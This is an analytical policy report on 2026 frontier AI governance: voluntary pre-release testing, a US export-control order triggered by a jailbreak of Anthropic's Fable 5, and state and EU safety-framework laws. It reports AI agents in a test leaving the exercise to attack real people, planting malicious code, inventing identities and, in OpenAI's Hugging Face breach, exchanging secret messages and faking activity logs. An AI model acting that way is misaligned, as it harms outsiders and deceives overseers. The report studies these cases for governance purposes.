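Some delays may have gone unnoticed, because developers rarely announce launch dates far in advance. A company could wait two weeks to repair a flaw without anyone outside knowing. If testers start early enough, the developer may also finish its repairs without delaying the release. The lack of documented cases is evidence against long or frequent delays, but only weak evidence against short ones.

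### AISI's tests of Mythos 5

In late July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of an exercise in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only approved organisations may use, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

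Sol took both of its actions in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), while Mythos 5 took actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). The difference is large, but the runs were not independent trials. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and some later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

AISI was partly responsible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agents to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits. AISI also had no live monitoring of the runs. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks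 that the challenges can be solved.

Anthropic made many changes that August, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test environment. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Before resuming the outside tests, it asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. For example, test environments should normally have no internet access, and the instructions should state which systems the model may interact with.

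AISI's report was only part of the reason for Anthropic's changes. On 30 July, five days before AISI reported its incident, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by another organisation. Anthropic says its changes respond to these cases as well as to AISI's. In Anthropic's cases, someone had left internet access open by mistake, whereas AISI had granted it on purpose. Anthropic's special procedure for tests that need internet access therefore fits AISI's case better, and is the change most likely to have been prompted partly by AISI's report.

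Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1, the next version, behaved better in a simulation of one of Anthropic's own July incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent (Anthropic, 2026). But this doesn't show that AISI's findings improved the model. Anthropic had not yet analysed the records of AISI's tests, and it suspects that changes to its training environments caused the improvement. It also warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

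### Anthropic withholds the next version

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that comparable American organisations received the model, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American developers. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That seems too strong, since Google had said that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release in 2025. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model.

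Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. It may have applied the same limit to testers as to users, since it allowed only selected American organisations to use Mythos 5.1. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that Mythos 5 had also been limited to American organisations and AISI had still tested it. AISI's embarrassing July exercise or pressure from Washington might have influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence for either. Around the same time, the European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

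The British government answered that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's Astra before release, so the decision could have been a single exception. TNW suggested watching whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model and whether OpenAI also began to hold models back. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. If the reports are right, AISI was losing early access to models from two of its three main suppliers less than three months after Narayan had cited that access in Parliament.

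AISI can still test such a model later if the developer allows it, and may find flaws that the developer then repairs. But it loses the chance to find them before anyone can exploit them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. American testers may therefore not make up for all the lost work.

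### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

Narayan defended voluntary testing in July but said that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The reports about OpenAI strengthen that argument, because AISI cannot influence a model if it does not receive it.

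Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute doubts that Britain can rely on AISI for much longer under the present kind of arrangement. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and so may see a network of foreign testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. On this view, a British law could start a dispute with the US government as well as with the developers.

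A law could also miss some models. Britain can set conditions for products sold there, but these would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain. They might have covered Fable 5.1, the generally available version, which uses the same underlying model with more restrictions. Parliament would therefore have to decide whether a test applies to the product on sale or to the model underneath it. eWeek raises the question of whether testers should examine the model alone or an agent equipped with tools, passwords and internet access. AISI's July exercise is a good argument for testing the agent, since Mythos 5 could not have contacted anyone without an internet connection.

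Compulsory access would not guarantee safer releases unless officials could also act on the results. Suppose a law required developers to give AISI every model 30 days before release, but AISI could only send them a report. Developers could no longer refuse access, but they would still decide whether to launch.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a more formal testing process in the United States but kept it voluntary. It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government has the model for up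 to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it. The developer can help officials choose these partners.

The order is weaker than an earlier draft. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a version under which developers would have shared models at least 90 days before public release. The order's 30 days aren't directly comparable, because they end when partners get the model. If partners get it a month before the public, the government could see it 60 days before the public does. More importantly, the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gives the government one day's access is within the terms of the order.

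The administration had also considered mandatory reviews, according to the Miami Herald. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* links the president's change of mind to calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. The final order rules out using its testing provisions to create a licensing or approval requirement. Under the order, officials will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". This could limit the order's effect on models, since developers cannot fix flaws that officials do not tell them about.

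The order still makes it easier to release a model in stages. If a model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks that receive it a few weeks before the public can use it to repair their own systems first. This could reduce risk even if the developer does not change the model.

### A framework that companies had to memorise

In early August, officials showed developers the unpublished framework for carrying out the order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees. They could not scan or photograph the document, so they were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

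Outsiders rely on accounts from people at or near the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) describes a framework for closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition, and various officials conduct the review rather than a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Testers then learn more about the final product, but developers have less time to fix it.

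During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees may use it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, thinks these limits may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, taking part would disrupt a company's research, because developers use their unreleased models for it. The limits would also address the danger that a model does harm before its release, which most pre-release testing ignores. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July included one that OpenAI had never released. But a company could reduce the disruption by submitting the model late or only for a few days.

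The framework excludes models with open weights, which leaves out the leading Chinese developers, though they would have little reason to volunteer anyway. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". American developers have good reason to want that after seeing the government use export controls against Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He may be right that companies feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. If so, the scheme could affect releases despite having no formal power, but through officials' discretion rather than published rules.

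The models that have gone through the framework are not publicly known. Shortly before the framework existed, the government worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6, and Google gave officials early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Mythos 5.1 came out after the August meeting and went to American testers first, but the reports don't establish whether Anthropic submitted it under the framework.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

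CAISI used to publish some of its evaluations. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House that month to let CAISI publish again. He argued that its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about flaws in Chinese models. By November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader, ABC News reported.

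Officials have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on a weakness could help an attacker. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that people involved also defended keeping the framework secret, saying it would continue to change. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

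Secrecy also skews what the public learns. Developers can still describe a flaw that they fixed quickly, but have little reason to mention one that they left in place. If CAISI publishes nothing, the public record will consist mostly of successes, whether or not testing usually succeeds. AISI sets a better example. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, which the model did in three of ten attempts. AISI's August report included mistakes that AISI itself had made.

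Even AISI's publications mainly describe what models can do. To judge whether testing affects releases, outsiders would need to know when testers received each model, how many serious flaws they reported, how many the developer fixed before launch, and whether the launch date moved. An institute could publish those facts without revealing how the attacks worked.

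## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

The clearest case of a government changing what a frontier developer released was an export-control order that involved no testing agreement, though whether the order made anyone safer is much less clear. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but withdrew both models from all users that night. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises.

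### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. A small group of trusted organisations got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government several times beforehand and that the government had not objected. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

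On Thursday evening Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

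Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to Axios' source at the company, they called at 1 pm and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

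In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). This covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It didn't cover American citizens, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to its competitors would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models.

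Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable stayed offline, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

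### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or comment period. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

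Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using that provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

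Lawyers also doubted that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Under the department's rules, a company exports technology when it sends it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Fable's users send requests and receive answers, but the model's weights stay on a server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department has said potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department gave similar advice on remote access to software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

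The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might reveal some of the technology after all, because a foreign developer can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review notes that the rules don't count object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though experts can laboriously work out the source code from it.

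Rozenshtein considers the other reply, that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That could justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

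In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether the department had followed the notice procedure that the 2018 law sets for controls on emerging technologies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority and that losing access to the model threatened Legion's survival. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never decided whether the order was lawful, and the same legal doubts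 would arise if the department issued another.

### What Anthropic changed

The most specific change was a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in over 99 percent of cases it blocks the technique Amazon reported. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

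Anthropic also made four promises to the government:

- It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

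These promises extend what Anthropic was already doing. It already had a testing agreement, and it says it had spent the previous ten weeks helping officials with the approach behind the executive order of 2 June. The promises could still matter if they bring testers in earlier or give them more resources, but they are worded too loosely for outsiders to measure how much Anthropic added.

The government has more leverage to enforce these promises than it had with earlier ones. In the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose them if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the exact terms are secret, and the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing. The firm clearly sympathizes with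 its former client's side, but on this point it is describing what the letter leaves out.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale might have been useful on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic were arguing about how serious one report was and had no agreed way to judge it.

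### OpenAI's staged release

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI also restricted a model. Two White House offices had asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July.

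| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected organisations | Not released |
| 12 June | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Not released |
| 26 June | Withdrawn | Over 100 US institutions | Small group of partners |
| 1 July | Public | Selected organisations | Small group of partners |
| 9 July | Public | Selected organisations | Public |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A White House official likewise told Axios that the government neither required nor granted permission, and that release decisions belonged entirely to companies. But OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused a request. Sam Altman told employees that a limited release was not the company's preferred long-term approach. OpenAI would therefore probably have released GPT-5.6 to the public sooner without the request.

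The influence of the order against Anthropic is harder to judge. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials were concerned because GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities to Mythos. The administration might have made the same request without the dispute, though OpenAI would have found it easier to refuse.

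During the 13 days, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" following its discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He may have meant changes to the safeguards or only to the release plan. If he meant the safeguards, the delay did more than postpone whatever risk the model posed.

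### The order caused the withdrawal

The events of a single afternoon strongly suggest that Anthropic would have kept Fable online without the order. Officials asked it for hours to withdraw the model, and it did not. It then received a letter that threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and took the model down within five hours. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order while obeying it, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to the product, so it had plainly not been planning to withdraw the model anyway.

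The order probably caused the new classifier too. Anthropic considered the behaviour Amazon had elicited to be routine defensive work, and blocking it annoyed paying customers. Anthropic might have patched the bypass eventually, as developers often do, but without government pressure it would have had little reason to do so as quickly.

The order may not be the only reason for the promises. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale. The order would still have had an influence, because investors would worry much more about a government that had already switched off the company's best models.

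### Did it reduce risk?

Anthropic's tests suggest that the withdrawal denied attackers little capability. Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models. All of these models stayed available while Fable was offline.

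Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but others shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

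The withdrawal may have increased some risks. The organisations using Mythos 5 were supposed to be finding and repairing flaws in their software, and the order stopped that work for two weeks. Mythos also had fewer safeguards than Fable to begin with, so a bypass of Fable's protections was a poor reason to take Mythos away from trusted American users. The government did not ban those users by name, but it had demanded by phone that Anthropic take down both models.

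Officials saw the danger differently. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable, and a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Semafor also reported, according to Nolan, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it in their conversations. If officials had good secret evidence of such an attack, the case for the order would be much stronger than the public record suggests.

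*AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe AI risks, offers a defence of the order that does not depend on secret evidence. Anthropic had itself judged the model without its safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable posed a foreseeable risk to national security, and governments intervene when other technologies pose risks of that size.

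This is a good argument for giving governments the power to intervene, but whether it applies to Fable depends on how easily people could get round the safeguards. Amazon's report showed they could for one kind of task, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If its researchers thought this even of the old safeguards, the new classifier probably made only a small difference to safety.

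Lutnick did not have two weeks of analysis when he signed the order, so Anthropic's tests do not settle whether it was reasonable at the time. If officials saw a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) that the bypass would unlock the model's most dangerous abilities, taking the model offline while experts checked could be sensible, even though they would probably find nothing serious. But that reasoning supports a short interruption and a quick, independent check. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks.

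### Governance or state power?

The order's stated aim was to prevent severe harm from a frontier model, and by that aim it counts as frontier-risk governance. Critics doubted that this was its only purpose. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right. Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme hawkishness about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

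The administration also restricted GPT-5.6, a model with similar capabilities from a company it had not blacklisted, which supports Sacks to some extent. OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but it had agreed to that request. Hostility towards Anthropic could still have made officials less patient on 12 June, and nobody outside the administration can rule that out without seeing the evidence officials relied on.

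The case also reflects badly on the voluntary system that was supposed to deal with such risks. The government had early access to Fable and, by the company's account, did not object to its release. Either the danger was real and testing before release missed it or officials failed to act on it, or officials shut down a widely used product because of a report whose seriousness their own testers could have assessed. The president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of models, yet ten days later his administration required a licence for two of them.

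Other developers also learn little about safety from a secret order to one company. They do not know how serious a bypass must be before the government acts, or which safeguards would satisfy it. They do learn to agree when officials call, which one person familiar with the episode described to Axios as the "ultimate effect". This could make them more careful with powerful models. It could also make them less open, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned. A company that shares a problem with officials may be giving them grounds to shut it down.

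Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in that country in 2023, so there was already little doubt that a state had power over an AI product. The June order showed that the US government can make a leading developer withdraw its best model worldwide in an evening. This is strong evidence that legal force changes conduct where requests fail, but weak evidence that the measures adopted since 2022 work, because officials acted on a company's phone call and used a law written for other purposes.

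A law written for this purpose could set a procedure in advance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an independent agency that would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and 30 days to publish a written decision. The agency might require only a patch and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and could restrict access to a model if the threat were worse. Under such a system, Amazon's report would probably have led to much the same classifier without everyone first losing access to Fable.

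## Do laws that require safety frameworks add force?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can now sue a company that violates its own framework. The law probably pushed some reluctant developers to publish more, but no penalty under it has become public. When California took OpenAI to court in November 2026 over its escaped agents, the state used older laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices.

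### What the laws require

SB 53 applies mainly to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of its weights and the dangers of using its models internally. It can change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if more than 50 people could be killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage caused, in a single incident involving a model that gives expert help with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious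 crime without human oversight, or evades control.

These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller companies that train such a model have lighter duties, and the statute sets no fine for them.

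New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept a rulemaking power that California lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, so it could tighten the requirements without a new statute. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

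The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A signatory writes a safety framework, gives it to the EU's AI Office, reports on each model before release and notifies the office of serious incidents. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

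| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
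| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission, with fines from August 2026 |

### What changed as the deadlines approached

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law could therefore change the most at companies that had done little. The clearest example is xAI, which issued a framework citing SB 53 two days before the law took effect. This fits the Future of Life Institute's finding that frameworks became more complete as legal deadlines approached.

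In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but ignored the deadline, so it may have signed because of the law. But the AI Office, rather than the public, would see the resulting framework.

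The number of incidents that companies have reported to California is not public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

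SB 53 also protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on the company's response. If a warning contributed to a company's decision to punish an employee, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a breach of SB 53, but has much less protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law, which is the situation these provisions were meant to address.

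### Companies still write their own rules

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, and kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The duty to comply applies to the framework a company publishes under the law, so Anthropic would not break SB 53 merely by missing a goal in its voluntary roadmap. Lying about the missed goal could break the law, because SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

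Keeping two documents is understandable, because a company that faces a penalty for every missed promise will promise less, and a voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals without legal risk. But legislators wanted to make the voluntary promises binding, and Anthropic's most demanding promises are still not in the document that the state can enforce.

SB 53 doesn't stop a company from weakening its framework either. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, almost two months after the law took effect. Even if the promise had been in the framework that the law requires, the company could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification. The law does prevent a company from quietly ignoring a rule that is still in force.

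The Midas Project tested that protection in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. SB 53 allows a good-faith defence for misleading statements, but its section on penalties contains no such defence for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI would therefore have had to show in court that its reading was right, which is harder than showing that it had acted in good faith.

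No court has considered the question. It is not publicly known what the attorney general, Rob Bonta, did about the allegation, though his office could have investigated without announcing it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports another allegation the Midas Project made in September, about OpenAI's Astra models. The group claimed that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. This claim should be easier to settle than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a court could check whether the assessments were public when the models came out.

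### The hack that California did not count

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had disclosed the hack voluntarily, and Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft or alteration of model weights and the loss of control of a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. A third is harm on the scale of the law's definition of catastrophe. The hack was none of these three, since it physically hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

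The fourth is closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mission Local reported that independent investigators from METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so that exclusion arguably doesn't apply. The state could still have doubted that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Its decision is defensible, but it means that a law meant to collect warning signs doesn't cover the most serious one of the year.

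OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. It was the first major developer to request changes, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This monitoring would cover a repeat of the July hack, but perhaps not a model that deceives its developer without attacking anyone else.

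Senator Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. It would also have required annual outside audits. SB 53 once included a milder requirement, independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed it to meet opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without compulsory audits, METR and its partner Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. They agreed to examine only 18 days of activity and not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor with legal powers could have asked what the company knew in May, when it first noticed irregular activity.

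The White House has since demanded much wider reporting than SB 53 requires. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. SB 53 would not have required anyone to report this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process. However, the practices that federal agencies published alongside the demand are voluntary.

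### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals just under eight minutes of that revenue, and New York's $3 million would equal about 23 minutes. The European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which is 11 days' worth, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. However, the European Commission would use revenue from the previous financial year, which is much lower for a company growing this fast.

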